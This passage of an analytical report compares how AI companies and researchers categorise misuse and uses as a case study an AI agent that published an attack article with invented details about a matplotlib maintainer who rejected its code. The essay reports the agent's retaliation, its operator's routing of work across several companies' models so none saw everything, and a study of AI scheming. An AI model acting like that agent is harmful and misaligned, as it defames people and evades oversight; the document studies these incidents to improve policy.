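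### Where the companies put the same misuse

New policies from OpenAI and Anthropic took effect in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. The table shows which part of each policy covers five kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Google, 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | "Protect people", beside sexual violence | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | Dangerous or illegal activities |
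| Harassment | "Protect people", beside threats and defamation | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | Sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities |
| Impersonation | "Empower people", beside fraud; copying a face or voice also comes under "Respect privacy" | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns | Misinformation and misrepresentation |
| Scams | "Empower people" | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | Misinformation and misrepresentation; phishing comes under security |
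| Political persuasion | "Empower people", which bans campaigning and lobbying | Democratic processes, which bans deception, intimidation and disruption | Misinformation and misrepresentation, which bans misleading claims about democratic processes |

All three companies ban sexual deepfakes, so the heading each one lists the ban under makes little difference when someone asks for a fake nude of a colleague. Google's policy lists intimate images under illegal activities, while its help page on enforcement, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives them as an example of content that violates privacy. The details of each rule matter more than the heading. Anthropic also bans threatening to share such images and building tools to produce them, so its rule plainly covers a programmer who wants help with a nudify app.

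The companies' harassment rules are much broader than the cyberbullying laws that American courts struck down. Google bans "the insulting of others" without requiring repetition, unequal power or serious harm. Unlike a county, a private company is free to set such a rule.

The companies' policies treat impersonation differently. Google bans it when the user intends to deceive and does not disclose the imitation. Anthropic's ban covers attempts to mislead people about where content came from, but exempts clearly disclosed parody. OpenAI lists impersonation beside fraud but does not define impersonation. Its privacy rule separately bans using someone's likeness or voice without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity".

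AI companies still classify even spam in different ways. Google treats it as a security problem, as Matwyshyn recommended in 2006, while Anthropic groups it with fraud, which is closer to what the marketers wanted.

The companies forbid different kinds of political persuasion. An honest leaflet for a named candidate appears to break OpenAI's rule against political campaigning but not Anthropic's or Google's rules. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* narrowed a blanket ban on campaign content to a ban on deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. According to Rijo, the November 2026 version dropped the specific ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting. A campaign may now be able to use Claude to write a different honest message for each voter, as long as it obeys the privacy rules.

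Changes like this also affect how much misuse a company finds. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules, which would be about five conversations. The older policy was still in force, so a request for personalised voter targeting could have counted as a violation then, but would not necessarily count as one now.

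Companies also move rules without changing what they forbid. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The rules against this were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so the company gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. Google regrouped its rules in 2024 and explained in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was adding no new policies and would enforce the existing ones as before.

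OpenAI once classified applications as well as harms. In 2021, according to its list of past changes, it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it moved to an "outcomes-based approach". A rule about tweet generators is easy to apply, but it stops harmless uses and doesn't cover spam written for other websites.

### Models that customers run themselves

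Mistral AI, a French company, offers many of its models for download, which gives it less control over misuse than a company that hosts its own models. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, an archive copy from 11 September 2026, lists impersonation and phishing as examples of fraud and scams. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* classifies false information that undermines a political process as misinformation. The company can suspend users who break the rules.

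Suspension has little effect on someone who runs the model on their own computer. Mistral AI's extra terms for customers who do so mention audio models that can clone voices, and the company requires these customers to obey the law and the usage policy. It may be able to sue a customer who breaks these rules, but it first has to find out about the violation. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers another downloadable model, gives an email address for reporting violations, so the category matters only if somebody notices the misuse and reports it.

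### The shared lists

Many companies and researchers borrow their taxonomies of harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs tests that compare AI systems, publishes one of the most influential taxonomies. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety test, from December 2024, has 12 hazard categories, including child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes, non-violent crimes, hate, defamation and privacy. A chatbot's grade depends on how often its answers violate the test's standard.

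Meta used an earlier MLCommons list for Llama Guard, a family of free classifiers. That list had 13 hazards, including elections, and Meta added a category for abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard marks each message as safe or unsafe and gives a category for each unsafe one. A small company that installs Llama Guard adopts these categories unless it changes them.

Neither version has a general category for harassment or bullying, and calling a classmate ugly fits none of the categories that cover specific forms of abuse. Threats come under non-violent crimes, sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, and attacks on someone's race or religion under hate. Defamation requires a claim that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

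AIR 2024, by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, is much longer. The researchers reviewed eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. They matched overlapping rules that used different words and identified 314 specific risks. These are grouped into 45 categories, then 16 broader groups, then four main areas: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The total partly reflects how finely they divided the list. Many entries combine one type of violation with one type of data or one group of victims, so the total doesn't mean that AIR covers 26 times as many harms as AILuminate.

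AIR combined everything it found, so a company can use it to look for rules that others have and its own policy lacks. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead kept only the categories that appeared repeatedly across OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, AILuminate, an American government risk framework and earlier tests, and merged near-duplicates. The result has 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Such a list is easier to use, but it may omit a new misuse that only one company has noticed.

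Broad categories can also hide distinctions that determine a company's legal duties. HarmProfile's "Sexual Content" category includes CSAM, grooming of minors, non-consensual material and adult pornography. That may suit a research test, but a company that recorded only the main category would not know which incidents it had to report.

Some taxonomies are designed for attacks on AI systems and leave out harmful content altogether. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) found no coverage of content safety in two widely used security lists, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP. A security team that used only MITRE ATLAS would therefore have no category for a fake nude. Cisco's own framework has 25 categories of harmful content and is the only one in the comparison that gets full marks on every point, though Cisco's researchers chose the points.

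### What the differences do to test results

Mariaccia and colleagues tested classifiers and general chatbots on 11 harm categories. GPT-4 first sorted the test questions, and a question counted as borderline or harmful only if two safety experts then agreed. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that three of the systems detected.

| System | Fraud and deception | Harassment and discrimination | Privacy | Sexual content | Expert advice |
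|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 20.0 |

Llama Guard 4 missed more than 40% of the questions about harassment and discrimination. The lack of a harassment category might explain part of this, but not all, because Llama Guard did no better on privacy and sexual content, which are both on its list of categories. Judging by the percentages, each category had about 30 questions, so the differences between categories are rather uncertain. The chatbots did better in most categories with only a simple instruction to decide whether the question was harmful.

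The researchers counted some requests for professional advice as harmful, but the chatbots mostly did not. OpenAI and Anthropic allow many such uses if a qualified person checks the result. A low score for expert advice may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as harm, and training a model to score higher might make it refuse reasonable medical questions.

The choice of test can change a classifier's apparent quality even more. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 35 classifiers, including their own, in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.71 on requests from the Aegis 2.0 test but 0.26 on the ToxicChat test. All 15 classifiers in the main comparison did worse on ToxicChat, though most by a smaller margin.

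Different definitions of harm may have contributed to the gap, but the researchers do not name them as a cause. Harmful messages are also rare in ToxicChat, which alone tends to lower F1 because false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. To isolate the effect of the taxonomy, researchers would have to relabel the same messages under two sets of categories and test the same classifier on both.

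A category score can also depend on which part of the category researchers test. Ma and colleagues put harassment, defamation and impersonation in one category, but their main comparison of 23 models tested only one subcategory from each category. They also tested nine of the models on all 57 subcategories. For the other models, the "Harassment & Defamation" score may not cover impersonation.

Oblakov and colleagues distinguish classifiers with a fixed list of harm categories, such as Llama Guard, from newer ones that accept a written policy while they are running. A company using one of the newer classifiers could add a rule on cloned voices without training a new one. The two highest-scoring systems in the comparison accept written policies, but the tests did not measure how well they follow an unfamiliar policy.

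HiveTraceGuard-Pro labels a message only as safe or unsafe, which took about 14 milliseconds in the researchers' test. A company can use that label to block the message, but another program or a person would have to work out the category of harm before the company could decide whether to report CSAM, show a helpline or warn a user about a scam.

### One cloned voice under three taxonomies

Suppose a pupil has cloned the head teacher's voice. He asks a chatbot to write half a minute of insults to be read in that voice, calling a named teacher lazy, ugly and stupid. He plans to post the recording in a class chat. He makes no threat, asks for no money and doesn't mention the teacher's race, religion or sex.

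Three taxonomies could apply: HarmProfile, the MLCommons list as Llama Guard 4 applies it, and the one in *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026). The browser tool in *Safety Nudges* checks a user's chatbot conversations against 14 categories and displays a small notice when it finds a problem.

| Taxonomy | Likely label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, in Llama Guard 4 | None, if the classifier applies the definitions strictly | The request reaches the chatbot, which may still refuse |
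| HarmProfile | Harassment & Defamation, which includes impersonation | In a safety test, a harmful answer counts against the model |
| Safety Nudges | Impersonation or fraud; perhaps also unsafe or toxic content | The pupil sees a notice and can ignore it |

The labels differ partly because there are two victims. "Impersonation" describes the wrong to the head teacher, whose voice was cloned, and "harassment" describes the wrong to the other teacher, who was insulted. HarmProfile covers both in one category, but someone reading only the main label would not know that a voice was cloned.

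The consequences differ because the taxonomies serve different purposes. HarmProfile helps researchers compare models, so its label does not help either teacher. Safety Nudges mainly helps people notice risks to themselves, such as flattery or false information, and never blocks anything. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change how they behaved. A pupil imitating his head teacher already knows he is doing so, and would learn little from the notice.

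The taxonomies would agree more closely if the script were slightly different. If the cloned voice asked parents to send money to a false account, the request would be fraud under all three. If it falsely accused the teacher of stealing from the school, the MLCommons definition of defamation would probably apply. The plain insults are harder to classify under the taxonomies, but the usage policies are fairly clear about them. Google bans insulting others, Anthropic bans humiliating them, and OpenAI's ban on harassment probably applies too.

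If a company with a rule like Google's installed Llama Guard 4, the classifier could therefore let the pupil's request through. It might still catch the request, since it flagged more than half of the harassment and discrimination questions in the test by Mariaccia and colleagues. But the company would be relying on the classifier to flag a request that the classifier's own definitions don't cover.

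## How a policy should classify a new misuse

Llama Guard could miss the pupil's cloned-voice insults because its list has no category for plain insults. A company that wants fewer such gaps has to decide how to define its categories. It can define them by what an output shows, what somebody did and whether the other person consented, how badly a victim suffered, or which technique the user used. It can also write general principles and have the model apply them to each case.

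Four tests help in choosing between these schemes:

- It covers misuse that nobody foresaw.
- It leaves lawful uses alone, such as satire, or a support worker's request for help in reporting a fake nude.
- Two moderators who see the same report reach the same answer.
- The label leads the victim to somebody who can help.

In February 2026, an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision) published an attack on a volunteer. The incident is hard to classify under any scheme because nobody can be sure that a person meant the agent to do this.

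### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. An AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal on 11 February under a rule that bars AI agents from dealing with the project directly, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of open-source projects' policies.

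The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It portrayed him as prejudiced, insecure and protective of his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says in his first post about the affair, which the AI Incident Database reprints, that the article also presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the article online.

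Shambaugh had an ordinary reason to refuse. He had written up the task to give new programmers practice, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The agent was right that he had turned it away for being an AI, but it had no evidence for the motives it attributed to him.

It is less clear who decided to publish the article. Six days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator claimed to have sent only brief instructions, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and to have neither ordered the article nor read it beforehand. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest a missing "not".

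Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He notes that the code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point in that time, and outsiders can see only what the agent did in public. His percentages are an informed guess, and he was the target of the attack. In either of the first two cases, the operator started the agent and left it running for six days after the article appeared.

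### Harassment, defamation or speech

Under usage policies as broad as Google's or Anthropic's, the article is harassment. A criminal charge would be harder to bring, because many harassment statutes require a course of conduct or an intent to cause distress. The agent published two hostile posts and put a link in the project's discussion, all within a few days, and the operator may not have intended any of this.

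Defamation describes the injury better, since the article attacked Shambaugh's reputation. American defamation law requires fault and a false statement of fact, and Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that the law also presumes an identifiable human speaker. Much of the article probably wouldn't count as a false statement of fact, because courts usually treat a guess about someone's motives as opinion. The invented details might count if they were damaging.

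Canadian law would help Shambaugh more. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) use the incident as an example in *When AI Speaks for Itself* and explain that a Canadian claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent. They think a court could hold someone liable for giving an agent its goals or for leaving out safeguards. In England and Wales, he would have to show serious harm to his reputation. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) discusses an American claim over a false statement by ChatGPT that reached only one reader, who knew at once that it was wrong. The article about Shambaugh reached many more people, but he would still need evidence of serious harm.

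If a person had written the article, the First Amendment would protect most of it as criticism of how someone runs a public project. That protection would restrain a prosecutor, but not a website or an AI company.

The incident may not be misuse by a person. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examined more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X for AI systems that pursued goals their users did not share. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and counts this case among them. The right response depends on who decided to publish the article, although Shambaugh himself thinks the distinction matters little because the damage is the same either way. A ban makes sense if the operator ordered the attack, but if the agent acted alone, the better remedy is software that requires human approval before the agent publishes anything about a named person.

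Both descriptions leave out carelessness. An operator who tells an agent to answer critics without asking first puts other people at risk. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) quote a computer scientist who compares this to letting a dog run loose, where the person bitten sues the owner, not the dog. They put 20 questions about accountability to the OpenClaw case and found accountability lacking on 17, partly because the agent was at first the only visible actor. The AI Incident Database lists both the agent and its unknown operator as deployers, so the operator is not overlooked.

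The technology site Ars Technica was soon careless too. It covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, then withdrew the article, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Nobody there seems to have meant him any harm either. On the evidence so far, the Rathbun article is harassment under company policy, is doubtful as defamation in the United States, and most probably resulted from careless operation.

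### Sorting by content, or by conduct and consent

A classifier can apply a content rule immediately, without knowing who is asking or why, and the same picture should get the same label every time. A content rule is enough for CSAM because companies forbid it whatever the user's purpose.

For most other misuse, the output alone doesn't show what makes the act wrong. A nude picture of a consenting model can look exactly like a sexual deepfake. A filter that blocks descriptions of fake nudes may also block a support worker writing to a platform on a victim's behalf. Human readers can also be misled when they see only the output. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog without reading his account or the discussion of the code. Read by itself, the article looked like a complaint from a programmer who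 had been treated unfairly.

A rule about conduct and consent describes what one person does to another. "Do not make sexual images of someone who has not agreed to them" covers doctored photographs, deepfakes and any later technique, while allowing images of an actor who agreed to the scene. It also identifies the victim, so a company knows whom to help. Spamhaus defines spam in much the same way. In practice, a company sees the request but not the relationship behind it, so it may have only the user's word that anyone consented.

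Consent is also the wrong test for criticism. Politicians do not consent to satire, and Shambaugh had no right to veto articles about his work on a public project. Consent suits rules about people's bodies, voices and inboxes, but rules about reputation need other elements, such as a false statement of fact or a campaign against a private individual.

### Sorting by severity, or by method

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 types of harm. It also distinguishes classes of victim, from living individuals to ecosystems, and accounts for how long a harm lasts and whether it can be undone. It counts any adverse effect as a harm, intended or not, so few new misuses would fall outside it. The Rathbun article fits "Defamation and Public Shaming", whoever was behind it.

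The scheme is so broad that it also covers lawful speech, since good satire has an adverse effect on its target. Severity is hard to judge while an incident is still unfolding. Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post and "effective" in his second, a day later, and a moderator rating its severity would have had to choose between the two. The scheme is more useful for prioritizing reports than for classifying them.

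*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 191 cases of misuse, drawn from media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, by tactic. The tactics include impersonation (acting as a real person), sockpuppeting (inventing a persona) and jailbreaking (removing a model's safeguards). Engineers can use these categories to see what to defend against. Most of the cases needed little technical skill, which suggests that companies should worry about misuse of ordinary features at least as much as about elaborate attacks.

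Satirists and swindlers use the same tactics. Kohls's mock Harris advertisement and a fake call for bail money both copy a real person's voice. Marchal and colleagues classify misuse by tactic, but they give intimate images and CSAM separate categories, even though people make them with the same techniques as other fakes. They explain that this material does unusual damage and that companies generally forbid it regardless of how it is used. They also define misuse as deliberate, so their taxonomy doesn't cover the attack on Shambaugh if the agent acted alone.

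*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political uses of AI in Taiwan and India, found a wider range of uses than local journalists and fact-checkers, who were looking mainly for deception, had expected. A list of known tactics can narrow what people look for in the same way. Classes can also be too broad to be useful. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) fits all 133 incidents in its sample into nine classes, but 81 of them are in a single class, "Misuse", which covers deepfakes, disinformation and employees who use chatbots without their company's approval. A class this large makes it easy to cover every incident, but people cannot use its label to find the right help, because it applies to both a forged nude and an unapproved office chatbot.

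### Leaving it to judgement

A company can also give its model principles instead of a list. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It mostly gives the model considerations to weigh, such as how likely and severe a harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the people affected consented. It also sets a few absolute prohibitions, including one on producing CSAM. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked instructions and worked examples, but it too directs models to look beyond the literal wording of a request to its purpose.

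This approach handles unforeseen misuse best. The constitution sets a higher standard for what a model does without instruction than for what it does at a user's request, and the Model Spec requires agents to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects. Either principle would count against an unrequested attack on a stranger, without anyone first having to decide whether it was harassment. A model that understands context can also distinguish parody from fraud more often than a keyword filter can.

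Judgement is weakest on consistency. The same model may answer differently when a user rephrases a request, and a person who gets a refusal has no definition to check it against. Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models answered questions they had themselves classed as harmful, so recognising a harm doesn't guarantee restraint. Principles written for a model also don't help the victim after the harm has happened.

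The agent's personality file was a crude attempt to govern by principle. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and added that "Everything else is fair game". It also included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to stand down. The companies' documents are far more careful, but they too depend on the model to settle conflicts between principles.

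The table applies each scheme to the Rathbun article under both accounts of who was responsible.

| Basis of the scheme | Label if the operator ordered the article | Label if the agent acted alone | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Insults about a named person | The same | A block, if the classifier reads the article as abuse |
| Conduct and consent | Harassment by the operator | Careless operation, if the policy has such a rule | A ban for an attack; compulsory human review for carelessness |
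| Severity and victim | Public shaming of an individual | The same | A place in the queue of reports |
| Method | Sockpuppeting | Not misuse | Checks on invented personas, or nothing |
| Judgement | A request to refuse | An action to avoid | No article, if the model judges well |

Conduct is the best basis for a policy, because only the conduct scheme gives the two accounts different and suitable responses. A company can still use the other schemes for narrower jobs, such as content rules for CSAM, severity to decide which report to handle first, method to identify what engineers should fix, and judgement for requests that no rule covers.

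### Several labels for one incident

A company can record the Rathbun article under three labels. "Harassment" leads to support for Shambaugh, "possible defamation" to the preservation of evidence, and "unsupervised agent" to a warning for the operator. A moderator who has to choose one label will lose the responses attached to the other two.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and let each post carry as many labels as applied. But the label for user frustration was on 45% of the posts, which makes it little help in deciding what to do. When two researchers checked the labels on 60 posts, they agreed with each other on only 71.7% of them, partly because many posts were ambiguous. Allowing several labels therefore preserves more information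 but doesn't make moderators agree.

Another objection is that everyone may assume someone else is handling the case, or that a user may receive three penalties for one act. A company can avoid both problems by putting one team in charge of each incident and having it set a single penalty. The company can then use the labels to decide what help to offer and what to record.

### A provisional category with a review date

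Categories tend to outlast the reasons for them, so a company could add a new one on a trial basis. The company would describe the conduct plainly, for example "an agent published hostile material about a person without human review", tell moderators what to do in the meantime, and schedule a review for six months later. The reviewers would then keep the category, merge it with another or drop it.

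Social media posts can show when a new category is needed. Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from such posts rather than an expert list, with 12 categories and 47 subdivisions. One covers grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, a harm missing from all the expert taxonomies they reviewed. Posts about this grief rose within days of a model's withdrawal. Another covers agents that take unapproved actions. Posts about this rose steeply in early 2026, as OpenClaw and similar software spread.

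The Reddit list has blind spots as a warning system. Of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy based on expert literature, it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. People post about what happens to them, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. In one check, about three in ten of the posts the model picked out did not describe a harm from AI. A rise in posts is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to justify banning anyone.

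The provisional name for an event should not assume its cause. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a 2026 talk, McGregor recalls the 2018 search for a word to describe such events. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" were unsuitable because they leave out intended harm, while "misuse" suggests that the harm was intended.

Temporary categories can easily become permanent because nobody has a reason to reopen them. Having each category expire unless reviewers renew it would prevent this. Reviewers should not let a category expire merely because cases are rare, since the few victims would lose their protection. Users also deserve to know a rule before a company punishes them under it, so during the trial period the company could publish the category and limit enforcement to removing material and issuing warnings.

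### Response rules separate from names

A policy can base urgent steps on the facts of a case instead of its harm category. A moderator can ask whether the material is still online, whether it shows or names a real person, whether that person is a child, and whether anyone is in danger. The answers are often enough to decide whether to hide a post immediately, even if colleagues still disagree about how to classify it.

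Matplotlib's rule let Shambaugh close the request because it came from an agent, without deciding whether the agent was malicious or its code was bad. Of the policies that *Regulating the Machine Contributor* compares, it was the only one that anyone enforced against this agent. But the rule applied only within the project, so it did not cover an article on another website.

A policy cannot completely separate its response to a misuse from the name it gives that misuse. An American company must report apparent CSAM because the law defines that category, and a court can award damages for defamation only if the claimant proves its legal elements. Names also help victims recognise a wrong and find others who have suffered it. A sensible policy would base urgent measures on the facts and use named categories for legal duties, penalties and public explanations.

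### Asking victims

Victims can tell a company whether its terms make sense to them, but they may not agree on one term or use one consistently. In three posts Shambaugh called the article a hit piece, harassment, defamation, an attempt to "bully" his project and, in security jargon, an "autonomous influence operation". Rowe and colleagues describe people who said they had suffered "revenge porn" after strangers used an AI tool to undress them in photographs. McGlynn and Rackley have good reasons to reject that term, but people who use it will have more trouble finding a reporting form that leaves it out. A company can use the more accurate term as its heading and still include the familiar one in its search results.

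Asking victims what they want to happen is at least as important. A standard response to harassment is to delete the offending account, but that would have destroyed the public record that Shambaugh wanted to preserve. He asked GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, to keep the agent's account. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and withheld clues to the operator's identity because he did not want a witch hunt.

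The victims who reply to a consultation may not be typical, and people who have suffered from a fake may want a rule broad enough to cover satire. A company should consult victims mainly on names, forms and support, and also hear from satirists and other lawful users before it decides what counts as a violation.

### Rules that a classifier can read

A new category has little effect if the company's software cannot apply it. Some newer classifiers accept a written policy, so a company using one can add a paragraph on unsupervised agents the same day. Rowe and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They gave a general language model written definitions of 59 possible labels and no labelled examples, and 89.2% of the labels it assigned to the 60 posts were correct. When an early version of their filter picked up general complaints about account access, they edited the instructions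 to exclude such complaints.

That check was small and did not measure how many correct labels the model missed. The Reddit users were not trying to fool the model, whereas someone who wants a fake nude will try several wordings. A rule that is easy to change can also change too often, so two users get different answers to the same request in the same week. Before each change, a company should test the old and new wording on a fixed set of past cases that includes parodies and requests from victims, and keep a dated record of what changed.

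For the Rathbun case, the new rule might read: "An agent may not publish criticism of a named private person unless a human has read and approved it." A satirist could still publish through an agent after reading and approving the piece, and the rule would apply whether the operator was malicious or careless. It would be hard to enforce. The operator said the agent switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it was doing, so a classifier at any one company might have received only a request to tidy up a blog post.
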